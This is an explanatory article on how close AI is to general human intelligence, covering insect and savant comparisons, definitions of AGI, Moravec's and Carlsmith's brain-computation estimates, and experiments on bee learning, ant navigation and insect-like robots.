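# How far AI is from general human intelligence: the insect and savant comparisons and the research problems that remain

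## What the comparison claims, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence in a person or an animal, such as playing chess or recognising a face. For decades, people have used two comparisons to describe how far the field had got. The first is with insects, and holds that a machine has no more intelligence than a cockroach. The second is with savants, people who combine an extraordinary skill with a marked disability, because a machine may beat everyone at one thing and be helpless at the rest. People usually drew the same conclusion from both comparisons, that general intelligence of the human kind was still a long way off.

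The physicist Michio Kaku made the insect comparison in The Independent's *Technological Notes* in the late 1990s. Kaku rated the rover then on Mars, one of the most advanced robots of its day, below a healthy cockroach. "Even a cockroach knows how to flee when spotted on your kitchen table", Kaku wrote, whereas a rover swatted by a Martian's tentacle would need hours to work out that the tentacle was not a rock. Kaku later made the same comparison about the best robots in Japan and at MIT, in an answer for the website Big Think.

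The savant version became popular after May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* records, with some irony, that humanity's defenders dismissed Deep Blue as a "mechanistic idiot savant" (an old and offensive term) and compared the match to a pole-vaulter competing against a helicopter. As late as early 2023, Jim Lynch (2023), in *Brilliant but Brittle*, told an audience of actuaries that AI systems were "brilliant at a single task but befuddled by any other", and that this would not change soon.

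### Level and breadth

The insect comparison is about level, or how well a machine performs, while the savant comparison is about breadth, or how many kinds of task it can perform at all. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, so it fits the savant description but not the insect one. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any request. Those models had a low level but wide breadth. Evidence that refutes one comparison therefore may not refute the other.

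Writers often conflate level of intelligence with breadth. *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* (2020) describes an algorithm that can play chess better than anyone, "yet its IQ is zero". This is a claim about the algorithm's level, but it is based only on the algorithm's lack of breadth.

"Insect-level" can also refer to either computing power or behaviour. The roboticist Hans Moravec matched computers with animals by their estimated processing speed, while Kaku meant behaviour. A computer could easily be faster than an insect's nervous system and still steer a robot worse than the insect steers itself.

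The insect comparison also assumes that minds stand on a ladder, with insects near the bottom and people near the top. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020) argues that researchers need not build a worm-level or wasp-level intelligence before attempting a human one. Evolution has given such animals idiosyncratic circuits that work well in one ecological niche, and an engineer who deciphers one of them may learn little about the next. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the ladder. They argue that goals and environments vary so much that any formula for combining them into one score is arbitrary, since an equally plausible formula would give a different ranking. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant system" for an AI that exceeds people in some fields and falls far below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel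 adopt this category, but they note that many autistic people find the savant label deeply problematic, and they introduce the term "strange intelligence" for such unfamiliar mixtures of strength and weakness. On their account, neither one bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to establish whether a system has general intelligence.

This is a good argument against a single ranking. Researchers can still compare a machine with an insect or a person on a stated task, and most of the useful evidence consists of such comparisons.

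### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI is a system that performs one task or a small set of tasks, however well. The standard example is Deep Blue. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) reports that it evaluated between 100 and 200 million chess positions a second and used rules of thumb to pick out the more promising lines of play. These methods were not easy to apply to other problems. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

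IBM met the same difficulty again with Watson, which beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy* in 2011. Shadbolt reports that an attempt to turn Watson into a physician, which seemed natural because the quiz covered general knowledge, produced a set of assistants for routine tasks. In a spring 2022 essay, he concluded that artificial general intelligence was "unlikely to be developed, or emerge, any time soon". Yet the same essay describes GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that people could adapt to a wide range of tasks. Models of this family were the first that the word "narrow" did not describe well.

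By contrast, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions differ on which people the AI must match and on which tasks.

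### Three definitions of AGI

Legg and Hutter offered a definition of intelligence in general, with no human being in it. Intelligence, they wrote, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By an agent they mean anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

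Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most.

Deep Blue does badly by this measure. Its V is very high for chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with an almost trivial learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times in ten it takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would presumably lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it gets the higher score.

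The formula captures why breadth matters, but it is flawed as a practical measure because, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, nobody can compute K, only approximate it. It also combines level and breadth into one total, which alone cannot distinguish a mediocre generalist from a brilliant specialist with a few other skills. Nor does it mark a point at which a machine becomes an AGI.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", rates a system's performance separately from its generality. The paper, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses five levels for performance and classes generality as either narrow or general.

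| Level of performance | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
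| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | The chess program Stockfish | None yet |

The levels from the second up compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. These tasks include learning new skills but not physical work, though Morris and colleagues accept that being able to do physical work would make a system more general. A September 2025 revision of the paper kept the "None yet" entries.

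The scheme has gaps, some of which its creators acknowledge. They name no set of tasks and say only that a system will have to pass "a very high percentage" of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose degrees of generality in place of the narrow and general columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they see breadth as a matter of degree and grade it in five steps by the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the choice of benchmarks and any later change to the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme, with no set procedure for revising either. That laboratory also builds the systems being assessed.

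OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher bar than DeepMind's "Competent AGI" because the system must outperform people and must be highly autonomous, and DeepMind grades autonomy on a separate scale. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition nearer to their fourth level. They object that some abilities we associate with intelligence have no clear market price, and that an economic measure would understate the abilities of a system that goes unused for legal or social reasons. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

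Other definitions differ mainly in the standard they use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult and takes its list of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, while the researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills. Which people AI is compared with matters a good deal. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that models can already do things most people cannot, such as win gold at the mathematics Olympiad, but that employers do not hire people at random for skilled jobs.

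### Where a chess program and a language model stand

The chess programs Deep Blue and Stockfish clearly belong in the narrow column, at the fourth and fifth levels respectively, and would stay in that column however much their chess improved.

A language model of 2026 belongs in the general column, but its level is harder to state. Early that year, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were current, Todd judged such models superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at programming tasks of several hours. The same models were worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, finding their way by sight, and dealing with someone who was trying to cheat them. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this unevenness, in which success on a hard task does not predict success on an easy one. The DeepMind rating depends on what a system can do across most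 tasks, so Todd left these models at "Emerging" despite their best results. The summer before, If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) had similarly guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child, while granting that the answer depended on what one meant by the question.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". The dispute is more about the definition of AGI than about the machines. Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth, while Morris and colleagues also require a minimum level of performance.

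### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how to change every weight slightly so that the word that actually came next would have got a higher probability. Developers repeat this over a large part of the text on the internet. Musser explains that good prediction requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Further training on human judgements of answers and on problems with checkable solutions makes the model follow instructions.

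After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The model answers a question by producing one piece of text at a time and adding each piece to the input for the next. Apart from what training left in the weights, it can use only what fits in its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation, any documents or images, and its own output so far. These contents are lost when the session ends unless a program has saved them, so a user who corrects a model on Monday may have to correct it again on Tuesday.

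Many models now reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps, often at length and out of the user's sight. They therefore use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. In these steps a model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start over.

An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps, using tools and observing the results. An agent needs a harness, which is the software around the model that passes it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, for example, the harness gives the model the bug report and a list of permitted commands. The model replies with a command to run the program's tests, and the harness runs them and puts the output into the context window. The model then proposes a change to the code, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass. If the window fills up, the harness can store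 a summary and supply it later.

A test score therefore measures the whole system, and the same weights may do well in one harness and badly in another. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, recommend testing the system as a whole because developers often do not disclose its parts and users never use the model on its own. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a system can count as more intelligent when it is given a tool, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Some people think the models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right harness. Todd doubted this in early 2026 because some of the gaps looked like gaps in basic skill, and added that a harness nobody has built yet is still a missing part.

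### The strongest models in December 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Working as agents, such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Models of this generation still make mistakes that few people would, especially when interpreting images.

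## Estimates of computing power, from insects to humans

The computing-power version of the insect comparison is based on a calculation by Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Because nobody knew how much computation a whole brain performs, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do and scaled up from it.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, marking an edge or a movement there, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Multiplying these figures gives:

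1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Moravec therefore put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec offered two checks on this figure, and neither is strong. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. But one byte per synapse was a guess, and the ratio reflects what computer buyers found convenient. The other check used Deep Blue, whose chess chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the human estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov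 could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction.

### The insect rating

Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec doubted that this would be enough to simulate a real neuron, but the figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. At this rate, a housefly, which Moravec credited with 100,000 neurons, is equivalent to 100 MIPS, about the same computing power as the self-driving vehicle Navlab had.

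In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) writes that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, "barely insect power", while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. He attributes this mainly to budgets per machine, which fell about as fast as computing got cheaper, partly because more research groups were sharing the funds. In the mid-1960s, American defence funding after Sputnik gave AI laboratories the use of $10 million supercomputers. The laboratories used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Moravec also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990 computers were so cheap that laboratories had no reason to buy cheaper ones, and the power available to each program doubled yearly,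 reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

Moravec's insect ratings are inconsistent. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) describes robots with 10 MIPS as "barely insectlike", but also says that personal computers matched insect nervous systems in 1999, when they had several hundred MIPS. His ratings for insects therefore range from 1 MIPS to several hundred. At 1,000 instructions per neuron, 1 MIPS corresponds to a nervous system of 1,000 neurons, a hundredth of the number he gives for a housefly.

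Some of this spread reflects real differences between insects. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a usual range of 100,000 to 1 million brain cells, with about 10,000 or fewer in the smallest insects. It puts the housefly at 340,000, more than three times Moravec's figure, and the cockroach, Kaku's example, at 1.2 million. By Moravec's conversion, a cockroach brain is equivalent to 1,200 MIPS. The computers that AI researchers used for thirty years were thus weaker than almost any insect, so the phrase "barely insect power" overstated their power.

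### Neurons, synapses and weight

Biologists have since produced better counts. Bock, Jefferis and colleagues, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped a fruit fly's whole brain from electron microscope images and found 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Raji, Potter and Louis (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, had earlier broken up fly brains and counted the stained cell nuclei, which gave a higher figure of about 199,000 neurons per brain. For the honeybee, *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 neurons in a worker, while *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000. *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery* puts the bee's synapses at a billion. The human figures come from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to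 Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The last two columns of the table apply Moravec's ratios, which work out at 1,000 neurons or 1 million synapses per MIPS.

| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | MIPS, from neurons | MIPS, from synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,000 to 199,000 | 50 million | 139 to 199 | 50 |
| Honeybee | 810,000 to 960,000 | 1 billion | 810 to 960 | 1,000 |
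| Human | 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | 86 million | 100 million to 1 billion |

Moravec preferred to scale by weight or volume, reasoning that evolution could as easily use two small neurons as one twice the size. His rate was about 50,000 MIPS per gram of brain. *Imaging Live Bee Brains using Minimally-Invasive Diagnostic Radioentomology* puts the weight of a honeybee's brain at about 0.001 grams, which is equivalent to 50 MIPS at that rate. A 1999 personal computer was therefore well ahead of a bee when scaled by weight, although it was behind when scaled by number of neurons. Raji and colleagues caution that how much information a brain can process also depends on the number of connections, the speed at which signals travel and the variety of neuron types.

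### Later estimates of the human brain

Anders Sandberg criticised the choice of the retina in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), arguing that the retina is a highly optimised, flat structure, whereas the brain's cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also preferred to scale by neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small, but this is a mistake, because the smaller multiplier lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. His other calculation did give a higher figure, 10 billion MIPS, by assuming 100 trillion links between groups of neurons in the cortex, each carrying 100 signals a second.

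Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals arriving at synapses. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. Much higher rates would take more energy than the brain uses. One operation per signal may be enough, because a signal mainly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount. Allowing up to 100 operations per signal covers more complicated chemistry and some models of learning. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the computation needed for simple models of when neurons fire falls within the same range. At these signal rates, Sandberg's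 estimate of 10 billion MIPS would fall to between 10 and 100 million MIPS.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

The true figure could be above or below Carlsmith's range. One research group needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would come to 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith also tested whether his method could overestimate by applying it to a computer chip as if nobody knew how the chip worked. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick gave 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a chip that actually performs 10¹⁴, an overestimate by a factor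 of 200,000. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way.

Carlsmith also reworked the retina calculation. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina does things such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the signals of individual retinal cells put the whole retina at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain is also uncertain, because the multiplier ranges from 1,000 to 1 million depending on whether it is based on weight, neurons, synapses or energy. Carlsmith treated the higher results as weak evidence, partly because the networks may be much larger than necessary. Programs that recognise a thousand kinds of object in larger colour images need about as much computation as one of these networks uses for 2,500 retinal cells.

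### Brains and current hardware

MIPS and FLOP/s measure different things, but if one instruction counts as one operation, Moravec's estimate becomes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is within Carlsmith's range and a tenth of what he thought was probably enough. The conversion is accurate to within a factor of ten at best, which is tolerable when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

In 2020 Carlsmith cited Nvidia's V100, a chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip from 2022, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and the B200, announced in 2024, at a little over twice that. Colossus, the Memphis cluster where Elon Musk's xAI trains its models, opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which together could perform about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers have built larger clusters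 since.

A single H100 has the computing power that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain, or about that of five million fruit flies at 200 MIPS each. When Colossus opened, it had a thousand times the computing power at the top of Carlsmith's range. By about 2000, the insect comparison was already out of date in terms of computing power. Today's largest machines would fall short of a human brain in computing power only if matching one takes far more than Carlsmith estimated.

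These are peak speeds, however, and a computer also needs memory and fast ways of moving data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. By Moravec's estimates, one H100 is fast enough to match the brain, but it would take 1,250 of them to hold the brain's 100 million megabytes.

Moravec predicted that 100 million MIPS would reach home computers before 2030, and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second on 32-bit numbers and more on shorter ones. His hardware forecast, made a quarter of a century earlier, was therefore right to within a factor of about two. But he was thinking of general-purpose computers, and a graphics card reaches such speeds only on work that it can split into thousands of similar calculations,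 which is mostly what neural networks require.

### From computing power to ability

We cannot infer what a machine can do from these estimates. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate, matching its nervous system would take about 0.3 MIPS, which a laboratory could have supplied in the 1960s. Even if the true requirement is a million times higher, an ordinary modern computer can meet it. Yet Carlsmith reported that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts. The obstacle was that researchers did not know what the neurons do.

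In 2000, Moravec suggested that robots with 5,000 MIPS and the mind of a lizard might be able to do almost any simple chore by 2010. Computers passed that speed before 2010, but no such robot was on sale that year.

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, warned in a reply to Moravec's 1998 paper that speed was only one necessary condition and that a machine also needed the right structure. He cited the "fifth generation" AI project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and had produced little. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec had shown that progress followed hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there. They had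 chosen problems where they believed the bottleneck was how much a program knew, and faster computers would not obviously help with those.

Moravec replied that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". He said that mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country by 1998. Hanson asked whether it would then make sense to fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have enough in year 14. But he did not expect the ten to succeed by then, because they could not do enough trial and error. This concedes a good deal to Hanson, since hardware then sets only the earliest possible date and people still have to find the programs.

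The best support for Moravec's side is that faster computers also change how people find programs. His own early example is text-reading software. When common computers ran at 10 MIPS, programmers wrote it by hand, with a detector for each part of a letter. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Carlsmith makes the general point that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Language models have since acquired much of their knowledge this way, so Hanson's distinction between problems limited by knowledge and problems limited by computing power is less sharp than it was in 1998.

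But training takes far more computation than running the finished program. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Estimates of the brain's computing power cover only running a program, so they don't show how much computation and data it takes to produce one with a person's abilities, or even an insect's.

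## What insects can do, and what robots can do

Kaku's remark about the cockroach was about behaviour, so testing it means finding out what insects can do and giving robots similar problems. Over the past 25 years, biologists have shown that bees can do things psychologists once thought only animals with large brains could do.

### Bees that learn rules and skills

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes an early experiment that used a Y-shaped maze. At the entrance, each bee passed a sample, such as a coloured disc, and then chose between an arm marked with the same colour and an arm marked with a different one. The matching arm held sugar water, and the experimenters switched the arms at random so that a bee could not succeed by always turning left. Another group trained with black-and-white gratings instead of colours. When the bees trained on colours saw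 gratings for the first time, they still chose the match more often than chance would predict, which they could not have done just by memorising that a particular colour meant sugar.

In *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*, Eleni Shor (posting as guicost) describes a harder test that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2004. Bees saw a sample picture in one chamber and then chose among four pictures on the far wall of another. The training pictures were a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape, and the reward was behind the exact match. After three days and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees were right about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The researchers then put up new pictures, only one of which was the same kind as the sample. The bees again scored about 60%, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures by kind. They had to choose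 from a distance, and their eyesight is so coarse that each picture probably looked like a grid of 20 by 20 dots. The researchers kept rewarding correct choices during the test, so the bees may have learned something then, but testing in short bouts of about two visits per bee limited this.

Researchers dispute how much abstract thought this takes. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* proposes a mechanism that needs hardly any. Nerve cells respond less to something they have just responded to. A bee that has just seen a blue sample will therefore respond less to blue than to yellow, and it can learn to fly towards whatever produces the weaker response. The same mechanism works for gratings, smells or anything else, and the bee needs no richer concept of sameness. Bees also change their methods. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*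 reports that long training led bumblebees to drop a rule based on comparing the options, and instead to repeat a choice that had been rewarded and abandon one that had not.

Still, the simple mechanism gives the right answer on things the bee has never seen, which is most of what we want from an abstract rule. The experiments establish that insects can generalise, but they are much weaker evidence that insects reason about what they are doing.

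Bumblebees can also learn skills with no counterpart in nature. In one experiment, a bee had to pull a string to drag an artificial flower out from under a transparent table. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* includes footage of a bee that had just watched a trained one do it. She first tried to reach under the table with her tongue. After two minutes she pulled the string, let go too early, then came back and pulled again until she could drink. This looks like trial and error that started at the string because watching had drawn her attention there.

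In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), bees faced a harder task. They had to open a puzzle box in two steps, and only the second step earned a reward. Bees left alone with the box never solved it, and even the bees trained as demonstrators learned only because the experimenters temporarily rewarded the first step. A third of the bees that watched these demonstrators then learned the whole sequence without ever receiving that extra reward. The other two thirds did not, so the skill is near the limit of what a bumblebee can do.

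### How a desert ant finds its way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage on salt pans with no landmarks. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, they go as far as 1,200 metres on a trip that twists and turns, then run back to the nest in a straight line. They manage it by path integration, a running calculation of where home is:

1. The ant reads its direction from the sky, using the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light around it.
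2. It measures how far it has walked in that direction.
3. It adds this stretch to a stored "home vector", which holds the direction and distance of the nest.
4. When it finds food, it turns to the stored direction and walks the stored distance.

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. The nest is now 30 metres west and 40 metres south of it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the direct distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, so the ant can return by walking 50 metres instead of retracing the 70 it walked out. The ant could get the same result without calculating in numbers, using groups of nerve cells that each represent one compass direction and add up the distance walked that way.

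Biologists can check the calculation by moving the ant. *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant* describes an experiment in which ants walked 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a dish of cookie crumbs. The experimenters then lifted them into a parallel 30-metre channel with no nest in it. An ant moved this way still walks homeward and searches back and forth around where the nest should be, which shows that it is following a stored quantity rather than the sight or smell of home.

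Ants measure distance with some kind of step counter, though how they did it was a puzzle for decades. *Walking on inclines* reviews the possible explanations. Ants do not judge distance by effort, since carrying a heavy load does not make them misjudge it, and they make little use of the apparent motion of the ground beneath them. Wittlinger and colleagues settled the question in 2006 by changing the length of the ants' legs at a feeder 10 metres from the nest. Ants on stilts made of pig bristle walked about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest, while ants with shortened legs stopped before 6 metres. Both had taken roughly the right number of steps, but the steps were now the wrong length.

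Small errors in path integration add up over a long trip, so insects combine it with other methods. *Insect-Inspired Robots* reports that honeybees learn sequences of landmarks and take new shortcuts across ground they have explored. They also fly directly to places they know of only from another bee's dance.

### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

Most robots could not cross a room at a time when computers could already play good chess. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals superb at seeing and moving, so people do not notice how hard these tasks are. Deliberate reasoning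 evolved recently, and people are bad enough at it that a simple machine can compete.

In 1979, Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. It photographed the room, built a model of the obstacles, planned a path, moved about a metre, then stopped and repeated the process.

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks of MIT argued that a robot should use "the world as its own best model", sensing its surroundings afresh whenever it needed to know something instead of relying on an internal model. He built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors directly to motors and produced a complete behaviour. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer moved the robot away from anything that came close. A second layer made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that looked worth visiting. Higher layers could override the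 signals of lower ones, but the lower ones kept running, so Allen avoided people even while it was on its way somewhere. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

His 1989 robot Genghis looked like an insect, with six legs. It was controlled by a network of 57 very simple programs, no part of which described walking. One program pushed a leg back when it was forward, and another lifted a leg and swung it forward. Together these reactions made the robot walk. With infrared sensors added, Genghis followed warm things such as people.

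Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks at MIT, and its parts hardly communicated with each other. One behaviour drove it towards things shaped like a can. The arm reached out when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Herbert had no plan to revise, so if somebody handed it a can, the hand closed on it.

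Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. Brooks inferred from these dates that language and expert reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and react, and that AI research should start with insect-level intelligence.

The argument has two weak points. How long a capacity took to evolve is poor evidence of how hard it is to engineer, because evolution does not work towards a goal. And much intelligent behaviour concerns things that are out of reach of the senses, an objection the philosopher David Kirsh made in a 1991 reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* Even the ant is a problem for the strongest version of Brooks's view, because the ant's home vector is stored information about a nest it cannot see. The industry ended up combining direct reaction with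 stored maps. The first Roomba vacuum cleaners, which Brooks's company iRobot sold from 2002, crossed the floor largely by bumping and turning. In 2015 iRobot added a camera and mapping to its top model.

AI has also developed in the opposite order from the one Brooks proposed. Language models learned to write and reason from text before any robot could reliably clear a table. This fits Moravec's paradox well, but it contradicts the idea that researchers would have to build an artificial insect before a machine could use language.

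### Measuring a machine against a bee, and copying a fly

Shor used the 2004 bee experiment to make one of the few direct comparisons between an insect and a machine. The task was few-shot classification, which means recognising a category after one or a few examples. The bees scored 60% with four options. The machine, a 2019 neural network, was tested on small pictures with five options. Adjusted for five options, the bees' score would be about 55%. The network scored 72.8%, and the best other models of the time scored about 90%.

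The network also used far less computation than the bee, about 2 × 10⁷ operations for each picture. Using Carlsmith's figures for synapses and neurons, Shor estimated that the bee's whole brain performs roughly 10¹⁰ operations a second. About a third of the brain seemed relevant, and a choice took perhaps five seconds, so each choice required about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, a thousand times as many as the network used for a picture.

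That factor is very uncertain. The five seconds are a guess, and Carlsmith's estimates could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The comparison also favours the machine, because engineers built the network for this one task, while a bee's brain must also control flight, feeding and finding the way home. One reader suggested dividing the factor by about fifty for this reason. Another pointed out that it leaves out training, which accounts for most of a network's computation. The bees needed far fewer examples, having made about 80 visits, compared with the tens of thousands of labelled pictures the network had trained on before its test. However, evolution may have given the bees some of the relevant knowledge in advance.

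In *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (2024), van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon gave a 56-gram drone the desert ant's two navigation methods. The drone tracked its own movement and stored occasional snapshots of its surroundings, then used the snapshots on the way back to correct the accumulated tracking error. It could retrace 100 metres indoors with 0.65 kilobytes of memory for the route, about the size of 650 characters of plain text.

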